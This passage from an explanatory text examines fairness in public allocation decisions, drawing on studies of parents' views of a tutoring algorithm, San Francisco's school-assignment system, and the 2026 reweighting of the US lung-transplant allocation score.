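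Critics call this false consciousness, a Marxist term for people's mistaken beliefs about the system they live under. In "Let Them Eat Due Process", the psychologist Craig Haney argued that Americans' preoccupation with procedure distracts them from large social inequalities. A council could similarly hold friendly meetings instead of adding another bus, because the meetings cost less.

Defenders reply that somebody has to lose in many decisions, and that a fair hearing helps people continue to cooperate afterwards. Researchers also take a risk when they assume that they understand other people's interests better than those people do. MacCoun suggests checking whether people's beliefs about a procedure match what happened. A council could ask residents how much they think their comments changed the plan, then compare the answers with a list of the changes. If most residents believe they had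 influence but no start time changed, their approval is based on a mistaken belief.

This check can expose a sham consultation, but it can't show that the result is just. Residents could know exactly how little influence they had and still accept an unfair plan because they are used to unfairness. So the council also needs to check the plan against a standard of distributive fairness.

### Parents judge an imaginary algorithm

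*Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness* (Johnson and Zhang, 2025) tested how parents judge allocation by computer. Earlier studies had mostly relied on online volunteers and compared algorithms only with human decision-makers. In some, people doubted algorithms more for personal decisions than for mechanical ones.

Johnson and Zhang surveyed 4,378 current and former parents from a nationally representative American panel in November 2021. The parents read about a school district that couldn't afford a tutor for every student who needed one. The district was considering an algorithm that predicted which students would have to repeat ninth grade. Each parent compared the algorithm with one of four existing methods, assigned at random, and said which was fairer.

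In every comparison, a majority of parents thought the algorithm fairer than the alternative. The share was 81 per cent against a lottery that gave some students better odds and 61 per cent against a simple administrative rule, but only 54 to 56 per cent against school counsellors' judgement and against requests from parents.

These averages combine groups with very different views. Seventy per cent of parents with a college degree thought the algorithm fairer than parents' requests, compared with 40 per cent of those with no education beyond high school. The figures were 62 per cent for liberals and 32 per cent for conservatives. In their written answers, nearly all parents wanted tutors to go to the students with the greatest need, which explains the lottery's poor result. But some valued the algorithm because it ignored personal feelings, while others thought it would miss things that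 a parent or counsellor knows.

Less-educated parents' support for requests is surprising, because research suggests that schools respond more readily to advantaged parents. A method can therefore seem fair to people it tends to disadvantage.

The parents then read that the algorithm had wrongly rated students who often changed schools as having little need, because it lacked their old records. Many of these students came from poorer families, and none had got a tutor. At first, 63 per cent of parents had thought the algorithm fairer than the alternative, but after this update only 43 per cent said the district should use it. Among those who had favoured it, about 44 per cent of parents with a high school education or less turned against it, compared with 34 per cent of college graduates. The update described no faults in the other methods, so a fuller comparison might have produced a smaller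 drop.

### San Francisco families face a real one

San Francisco had been using an algorithm to assign children to schools since 2011. Families ranked as many schools as they liked. When a school had too few places, siblings of current pupils came first, followed by children from neighbourhoods whose schools had the lowest test scores.

The city used a version of a method called top trading cycles. In the basic version, a program links each child to their favourite school that still has places, and each school to the remaining child with the highest priority there. Some of these links always form a loop. Every child in the loop gets a place at the school they are linked to, and the program repeats the process with the remaining children and places. A family can't get a better place by misreporting its preferences.

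The designers of the school assignment algorithm assumed that families would accept the results as fair once somebody explained the method. Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021), in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, interviewed 13 parents, studied 12 discussions on Reddit and analysed 4,594 kindergarten applications from 2017. None of the parents interviewed felt they clearly understood the algorithm. Many families thought it was mostly random, and one parent said, "It could be bingo in the background for all I know." In fact, the algorithm used chance only to break ties.

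Parents exchanged complicated strategies for ranking schools, even though ranking them honestly worked best. Parents who disliked their assigned school wanted a different one more than they wanted an explanation. They could enter further rounds, but some got the same school each time and never learned why. Parents on Reddit recommended going to the enrolment office repeatedly, which is easier for people with free time. In December 2018 the school board voted to replace the system after finding that segregation had increased and many parents were unhappy.

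The share of families who got their first choice would have been a misleading measure of fairness. In 2017, 96 per cent of children with neighbourhood priority got their first choice, compared with 58 per cent of those without it. But the children with priority enrolled in schools where, on average, 45 per cent of third-graders met the state's English standard, compared with 57 per cent at the schools where the other children enrolled. Some families may have ranked only schools they could reach. One parent without a car rejected a school because getting there meant taking a kindergartner with special needs three blocks uphill in the rain.

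The interviews can't show how common these experiences were. Twelve of the 13 parents gave background details, and all 12 lived in households where someone had a bachelor's degree. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that their data include too few low-income, Black and Hispanic families, whom the priority rules were largely meant to help.

### Why surveys and real cases can disagree

The parents in Johnson and Zhang's study compared two short descriptions, and their choices could not deprive their own child of a tutor. Parents in San Francisco had to research dozens of schools, deal with a district they might already distrust and then live with the result. They could also compare their result with their neighbours'. Tutoring is an extra benefit, whereas a family that expects a place at the local school may see any other assignment as a loss.

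Survey experiments still have an important advantage in showing cause and effect. Because Johnson and Zhang assigned the comparisons at random, they can be fairly sure that parents' answers depended on the alternative. In San Francisco, nobody can separate the effects of the algorithm, the poor information and the shortage of places at popular schools.

Research by the political scientist Peter Esaiasson combined a survey experiment with a real case. People reacted better to a decision when they believed politicians had paid attention to their views, and listening and explaining worked better than following majority opinion. But people who disliked the decision found it hard to believe politicians had listened. So a council can't assume that a process that works in a survey will satisfy the people who lose out under its real plan.

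### A test before adoption

Before the final vote, the council should tell every household how the proposal would affect it. For a school timetable, this means listing the current and proposed start and finish times, any change of bus, and what the household would get under at least one alternative. The council should also publish the gains and losses for each group, including the largest individual loss, without identifying families in very small groups.

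It should then survey winners and losers separately. *Scaling Up* (Germann, 2022), a study of citizens' panels, focuses on decisions that go against people's wishes, because winners are likely to accept a decision however it was made. Suppose a town of 1,000 households gets these answers.

| Effect of the plan | Households | Replies | Would live with the plan | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
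| Gain | 600 | 300 | 270 | 90% |
| Little change | 280 | 70 | 49 | 70% |
| Loss | 120 | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 400 | 325 | 81% |

Four out of five respondents who lose out under the plan reject it, even though overall acceptance remains high at 76 per cent after falling when each group is weighted by its real size.

Acceptance among the losing households could be anywhere from 5 to 80 per cent, depending on how many of the 90 that didn't reply accept the plan. The council therefore visits 30 of those 90, chosen at random, and 12 say they would live with the plan. If the same share holds for all 90, that adds 36 households to the original 6, so 42 out of 120, or 35 per cent, accept it. Chance could put this estimate off by about 11 percentage points, but acceptance would still be below half.

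The council should decide which results would lead it to revise the plan before it sees these figures. For example, it might promise a revision if fewer than half of the households in any group of at least 50 would live with the plan, or if any child would lose access to medical care. Otherwise, councillors who like the plan could point to the 76 per cent and ignore the 35 per cent. The threshold of one half is a political judgement that councillors can't derive from survey results.

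A published threshold also gives people who would lose under the plan a reason to exaggerate. The council can limit this by asking what change would make the plan acceptable, and by promising a revision instead of a veto. It should put the same questions to people who would lose if the present arrangement continued, so that the test doesn't favour the status quo.

Even a plan that passes will harm some households in ways the planners didn't foresee, so people need a way to appeal. *Det är inte över förrän det är över* ("It isn't over until it's over"; De Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson, 2023) uses school closures to study how events after a decision affect its legitimacy. Appeals should be free and simple, with a deadline for the reply and a reviewer who can change the result. An informal system rewards those who can keep returning to the office, as San Francisco's families show. The council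 also needs some spare capacity, such as a few unassigned buses, so it can help one family without taking a service away from another.

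## Setting and revising weights in a system already in use: organ transplants in the United States

A donated lung has to reach a patient within hours, so it must be allocated under the current rules even while people are arguing about the weights. In the United States, the board of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets those rules, and a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees the network. Since 2023 the network has ranked people waiting for lungs by a weighted sum. In May 2026 it changed the weights, against the advice of its lung committee.

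### From ordered categories to one score

Under the older rules, a computer sorted candidates into ordered categories, for example by blood type and by whether their hospital was inside a circle around the donor's hospital. If the circle had a radius of 250 nautical miles, a patient 249 nautical miles away who could safely wait a year would come before a patient 251 nautical miles away who might die the next week.

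The newer method, called continuous distribution, removes these sharp boundaries. It rates each candidate from 0 to 1 on every attribute and combines the ratings in a weighted sum. The weights add up to 100, and the candidate with the highest score gets the first offer. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* gives the weights for lungs before and after the 2026 change.

| Attribute | Weight from 2023 | Weight from May 2026 |
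|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying within a year without a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Biology that makes a match hard to find (blood type, antibodies, height) | 15 | 14.2 |
| Being under 18 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Having been a living organ donor | 5 | 4.7 |
| Placement efficiency (mainly distance from the donor) | 10 | 15 |

The network also has to decide how to turn each fact about a patient into a rating. *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (Temple, 2025) describes the kidney committee's scale for distance. Candidates within 50 nautical miles of the donor get a rating of 1. The rating falls to 0.85 at 250 miles, then in a straight line to 0.25 at 500, and then slowly to 0 at 5,181. Making the curve steeper can have much the same effect as raising the weight on distance, so anyone checking a change needs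 to see both the curve and the weight.

### The weights hidden in the old rules

Before choosing new weights for lungs, the network wanted to know what weights the old categories had implied. RTI International, a research firm, used records of how the old rules had ranked candidates for each donor to estimate the weights that would come closest to reproducing those rankings. The method resembles a choice experiment, but uses past rankings instead of survey answers. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* (Alcorn, 2020) compares the estimated weights with those from a public exercise.

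| Attribute | Old rules (%) | Public exercise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 7 | 18 |
| Survival after transplant | 3 | 19 |
| Age | 4 | 22 |
| Distance or placement efficiency | 81 | 10 |
| Biology | 5 | 18 |
| Past living donor | none | 11 |

Although age had only a small weight, the participants in the exercise wanted children to come before adults. The old rules put adults ahead of children for lungs from adult donors.

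Distance has 81 per cent of the weight only when a candidate at the donor's hospital is compared with one 4,415 nautical miles away, farther than a lung could realistically travel. Like any weight, it depends on the range considered. If priority fell in a straight line with distance and nobody was more than 500 miles away, the 81 points would shrink to about 9. Distance would then have about a third of the total weight, and urgency a quarter. Alcorn likewise notes that at less extreme distances, proximity still outweighed every other factor but had far less than 81 per cent of the weight.

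### Asking the transplant community

The public exercise used the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare attributes two at a time. Of the 196 participants, 44 per cent were transplant hospital professionals and 31 per cent were in the patient group, which included recipients' relatives. The average participant spent eight minutes on it.

The groups had different priorities. Only hospital professionals ranked medical urgency first. Staff of organ procurement organisations, the regional bodies that arrange donations and offer the organs to hospitals, ranked priority for past living donors first, while every other group ranked it last or second to last. Procurement staff also gave placement efficiency more weight than any other group did, perhaps because they have to get the organs to the hospitals.

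The old lung score counted urgency twice as much as survival after a transplant. Every group wanted survival to count for more. The general public almost reversed the ratio, with 36 per cent for urgency and 64 for survival. The 2023 score gave the two equal weights. Some patients and some professionals gave extreme ratings in favour of urgency and others in favour of survival, so the average came out near the middle despite wide disagreement.

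A second exercise in early 2022 covered kidneys. Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, reports that 431 people compared eight attributes in pairs: medical urgency, survival after transplant, biology, being under 18, past living donation, waiting time, placement efficiency, and a "safety net" for people whose kidneys fail after a liver transplant. Medical urgency, described in the exercise as having no way left to receive dialysis, ranked first, and placement efficiency ranked last.

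Of these participants, 65 per cent were transplant hospital professionals, 10 per cent were patients and 1 per cent were members of the general public or others. Larkin warns the committee that "this is not a public opinion survey" and that the overall result leans towards the professionals' preferences. The report therefore also gives a version in which each of six groups counts equally. The problem there is that the general public and others, about four of the 431 participants, have the same total influence as some 280 hospital professionals, so each of them counts roughly 65 times as much as a professional.

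The wording mattered too. Participants had to compare "a very nearby candidate" with other kinds of patient, but the question didn't at first make clear how far away the other patient was. Four days after the exercise opened, the network told participants to assume that a kidney for the other patient would need a very long flight. Anyone who had already answered might have been imagining a much shorter trip, such as a two-hour drive.

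### From stated weights to desired outcomes

A committee can't tell from a weight alone how it will affect patients. Hardly any candidates have been living donors, so even a large weight on that attribute affects few rankings, whereas the weight on distance from the donor can affect every candidate's. A weight's effect also depends on how many organs become available, who else is waiting and which offers hospitals turn down.

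The kidney committee used the exercise to choose a first set of weights. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), which analyses national transplant data, then simulated them. After seeing the results, the committee began working with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and started from the outcomes it wanted. According to Temple, it aimed to keep access at least as good for people with blood types O and B, equalise access for patients with different levels of antibodies, limit graft failures and shorten the distances that kidneys travel.

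Suppose hard-to-match patients receive 20 transplants a year for every 100 people waiting, while others receive 30. The researchers simulate a range of weights and find that raising the weight on biology from 10 to 15 per cent of the score closes the gap. A committee that wants equal access can then choose 15 per cent without first having to agree on how much biology should count.

This requires many simulations, so their speed matters. Testing 50,000 policies one after another would take 34 years if each simulation took six hours, but less than nine days if each took 15 seconds.

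The committee still had to decide how much travel to accept for more equal access, but it could do so by comparing numbers of transplants and miles travelled. It also had to trust the simulator's predictions. When SRTR added hospitals' refusals to its model, the best version slightly underestimated how many kidneys go unused. No version could reliably predict how long a kidney spends in cold storage, and hospitals become less willing to accept a kidney the longer it has been stored.

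The kidney project originally aimed to introduce a points system with as little disruption as possible. In September 2023 the board told the committee to also reduce the number of unused kidneys and the number offered out of sequence, so the researchers had to extend their models and optimise again.

### The lung score's first two years

The lung score took effect on 9 March 2023 and soon needed a correction for blood type. People with type O blood can normally receive lungs only from type O donors, while type O lungs can go to almost anyone, so type O patients face more competition for a smaller supply. On 27 September 2023 OPTN changed how the score rates blood type, and it reported an increase in type O transplants three months later. OPTN also published the proposal for this change and the public's comments on it.

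One year after the new score was introduced, the lung transplant rate was 16 per cent higher than before. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of early studies, also finds fewer deaths on the waiting list, but longer journeys for organs and remaining disadvantages for patients with blood type O. These findings come mostly from comparing the periods before and after the change, so other developments, such as better ways to preserve lungs, could explain part of the improvement.

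The most serious complaint about the new system was that organs often didn't go to the people at the top of the list. Staff at an organ procurement organisation sometimes skip candidates, for example because they fear that a lung will become unusable before they have worked through the list. According to an HRSA representative, this practice, which the network calls allocation out of sequence, affected about 15 per cent of lungs and about one in five organs of all kinds in 2024. Some of these organs might otherwise have gone to waste, but the weights make no difference for a patient whom staff skip.

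In July 2025, HRSA paused all new policy work on continuous distribution, including the kidney project. HRSA's *Modernization in Action* (2025) explains that the network should first deal with out-of-sequence allocation and review known problems with its existing policies.

### The vote of November 2025

In October 2025, HRSA's preliminary analysis found that out-of-sequence allocation had risen and that the rise correlated with the introduction of the lung score. The board asked the lung committee to propose changes. On 30 October, three weeks before the board voted, the committee studied its first simulations of a higher weight on placement efficiency (OPTN, 2025).

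The committee's first recommendations included a short trial of a higher weight. OPTN (2025) lists three others: more simulations, a joint strategy for all organs, and implementing some efficiency measures the board had already approved. The board wanted a specific proposal by 20 November.

On 17 November the committee compared three new distance scales, each with its own weight. The minutes, from OPTN (2025), give these simulated results.

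| Distance scale | Weight | Typical number of hospitals among the first 25 candidates | Deaths on the waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: rating falls to 50% between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles | 18% | 14, down from 16 | Stable |
| 2: rating falls to 25% over the same distance | 15% | 14 | Slightly higher, but within the margin of error |
| 3: full rating up to 100 miles, then as in scale 2 | 10% | 15 | Beginning to rise |

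All three options shortened the typical journey by about 100 nautical miles. All 12 committee members who voted chose to leave the weights alone for the time being and keep monitoring. The Vice Chair then asked which option they would pick if the board insisted on acting. Three abstained and nine chose the second option, which the board adopted.

It waited mainly because out-of-sequence allocation of lungs had already begun to fall without any change to the score. Members also doubted that distance was the main cause. One pointed out that the first hospital gets an hour to reply and every further candidate adds 30 minutes, so working through 20 candidates can take 11 hours wherever they are. Reducing the number of hospitals near the top of the list from 16 to 14 would do little to shorten that time.

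HRSA's representatives replied that compliance had fallen most in the Northeast and Midwest, where the new score had changed allocation most, and hardly at all in the West. This is better evidence of the score's effect than a national before-and-after comparison, though regions differ in other ways too. The representatives also said that out-of-sequence allocation exposed the network to lawsuits, whose costs took money away from patients. They were more sceptical about the score's benefits, arguing that nobody could attribute the improvements to the score alone, but the same objection applies to the rise in out-of-sequence allocation.

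On 20 November the board voted 30 to 2 for the second option, as an emergency action. The minutes of the meeting (OPTN, 2025) record that members discussed the urgency of the problem, whether the recent improvement would last under less scrutiny, and what the decision meant for restarting work on other organs. They also heard that deaths on the waiting list tended to rise with weights above 15 per cent on every scale, although the committee's minutes describe deaths as stable up to about 18 per cent on the first scale.

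### What five points do to the order

The new weights took effect on 7 May 2026. The network raised the weight on placement efficiency from 10 to 15 and multiplied every other weight by 85/90 to keep the total at 100.

Suppose two patients, P and Q, are waiting for the same lung. P has 46 of the 90 points available for everything except placement, and Q has 40. P's hospital is farther away, so P has a placement rating of 0.2 and Q has 0.7. For now, their ratings stay the same when the weights change.

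| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 46 + 0.2 × 10 = **48** | 40 + 0.7 × 10 = 47 |
| After | 46 × 85/90 + 0.2 × 15 = 46.4 | 40 × 85/90 + 0.7 × 15 = **48.3** |

P has dropped from first to second, although neither patient's health has changed. The order switches once the weight on placement passes about 11.8 per cent, so even an increase of two percentage points would have been enough.

The proportional cut is neutral between patients at the same distance, because it never changes their order. But it makes distance count for more, relative to the other factors, than the increase from 10 to 15 suggests. Under the old weights, a full point of placement rating could make up for 10 points elsewhere. It now makes up for 15 × 90/85, or nearly 16, of the old points, so the trade-off rate has risen by 59 per cent.

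In the real change, the network also replaced the distance scale, so two patients could have swapped places because of the weight, the scale or both.

### Who loses, and who objected

Moving nearby patients up the list moves others down. In the committee's simulations, slightly fewer transplants went to children and to the shortest candidates, who need small lungs and already wait longer. An SRTR representative noted that short candidates are disproportionately women, and that having type O blood as well adds to their disadvantage. According to the board's minutes, the chosen option avoided most of the harm to children and type O patients, but short candidates remained particularly sensitive to the change.

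Access to donor lungs also depends on geography. In a letter to the network in June 2026, directors of lung programmes in California and Washington cited a study by Maryam Valapour and colleagues in the journal *Chest*. It found that even before the change, patients at West Coast hospitals had about 30 per cent fewer suitable donors available than patients in the Midwest, after adjustment for other differences. With the new settings, availability fell in every region and the gap between the best- and worst-placed hospitals more than doubled. The directors expect more deaths as a result. The study supports their claim about unequal access more directly than this prediction, because donor availability is not a measure of deaths.

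Regions with many donors also have complaints. *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (Okada, 2026) models what happens when regions merge their waiting lists. Merging wastes fewer organs, because an organ that suits nobody in one region may suit a patient in another. But if the shared list treats all patients equally, it can take so many organs from a region with a large supply that patients there do worse than they did under a separate list. Okada proposes adjusting priorities until no region loses. This uses the separate lists as the disagreement point, so a region keeps any advantage it had from being near more donors.

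Patients' groups objected to the procedure as much as to the result. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), an American charity, wrote in February to ask whether there would be a comment period and how the change would work. Its later campaign page, *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation*, complained that the board had invited no comments before voting, overruled its own experts and given no clinical evidence of an emergency. The page also says that modelling suggests more deaths among high-risk patients. That is a stronger claim than the committee's finding of a slight increase within the margin of error. Still, the simulations were rushed and can't rule out an increase, so they don't show that the change is safe either.

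The network expects the change to shorten journeys, simplify logistics and improve compliance, but acknowledges that it won't completely solve the problem of out-of-sequence allocation. Neeraj Sinha, who works for a member institution, first criticised the change but later defended it. Sinha argued that if distance counts for more, hospitals have less reason to let patients become extremely ill before a transplant, so people might live longer overall even if deaths on the waiting list rise for a while. No simulation has tested this, and it would be hard to check because a rise in deaths would fit both Sinha's theory and the critics' fears.

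### After the comments closed

The network accepted comments from 20 May to 3 July 2026. The Lung Transplant Foundation said that nearly 350 people had used its template letter to object by late June. Such letters show how many people a campaign can reach, but like the weighting exercises, they are not an opinion poll. On the last day, the lung programme at the University of Pennsylvania wrote that it supported continued evaluation of the score but did not believe the network had presented enough evidence (OPTN, *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, 2026).

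The foundation expected the board to review the comments and then vote on whether to make the change permanent. In August the board's agenda included a different approach to the same problem, a policy on offers made out of sequence (OPTN, 2026). In September the foundation's campaign page listed the comment period as closed and gave no decision.

Under the board's resolution, the change expires on 7 May 2027, 12 months after it took effect, unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it after considering the comments.

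### Who may change the weights, on what evidence and with what notice

Several groups had a claim to decide. Members of the public gave their values in the exercises, the committee had the medical expertise, the board held the formal vote, and HRSA oversaw the whole process. OPTN (2026) minutes from February describe the emergency change as a response to an HRSA directive.

A board can have good reasons to overrule specialists. Lung doctors work at hospitals that gain or lose by a change in distance points, and they don't have to answer for the network's legal costs. The public exercises don't settle the matter. Participants ranked placement efficiency at or near the bottom, but nobody had asked them how much medical priority they would give up to have more organs go to the person at the top of the list. A board that overrules its committee should at least say in writing which of the committee's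 claims it rejects and why. That would have been especially useful here, because the board and the committee disagreed about whether distance caused the problem.

They also needed to agree on what would count as success. HRSA's representative thought results would be available about two months after a change. That may be long enough to see whether hospitals are following the list, but it is too short to detect most changes in deaths. Suppose 240 people a year die while waiting, or 40 in two months. The two-month count would often vary between 28 and 52 by chance alone, so a policy that caused four extra deaths every two months would be hard to distinguish from chance at first. The network should decide in advance how long to watch each measure, and include earlier signs of harm, such as patients becoming too ill for a transplant.

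Ideally the network would also change one thing at a time. Out-of-sequence allocation was already falling when it changed the weight and the distance scale together, so it will be hard to tell whether any further fall is due to the existing trend, the new weight or the new distance scale. Publishing the figures by organ and region would help. In June 2026, a month after the change took effect, a board member asked for a public tool that would show them by organ. Staff were still developing it, according to the minutes (OPTN, 2026).

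Emergency powers make sense when people would die while the board waited for comments. But 168 days passed between the vote and when the new weights took effect. At the same November meeting, the board planned a 30-day comment period for a different policy, so it could have held one on the lung score without delaying the change. It could also have used the time to simulate the effect on each hospital and tell patients how their scores would change.

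The expiry date is the best part of the board's procedure, because it prevents a temporary change from becoming permanent through neglect. It will work as a test only if the board publishes the results well before May 2027 and says beforehand which results would lead it to restore the old weights.
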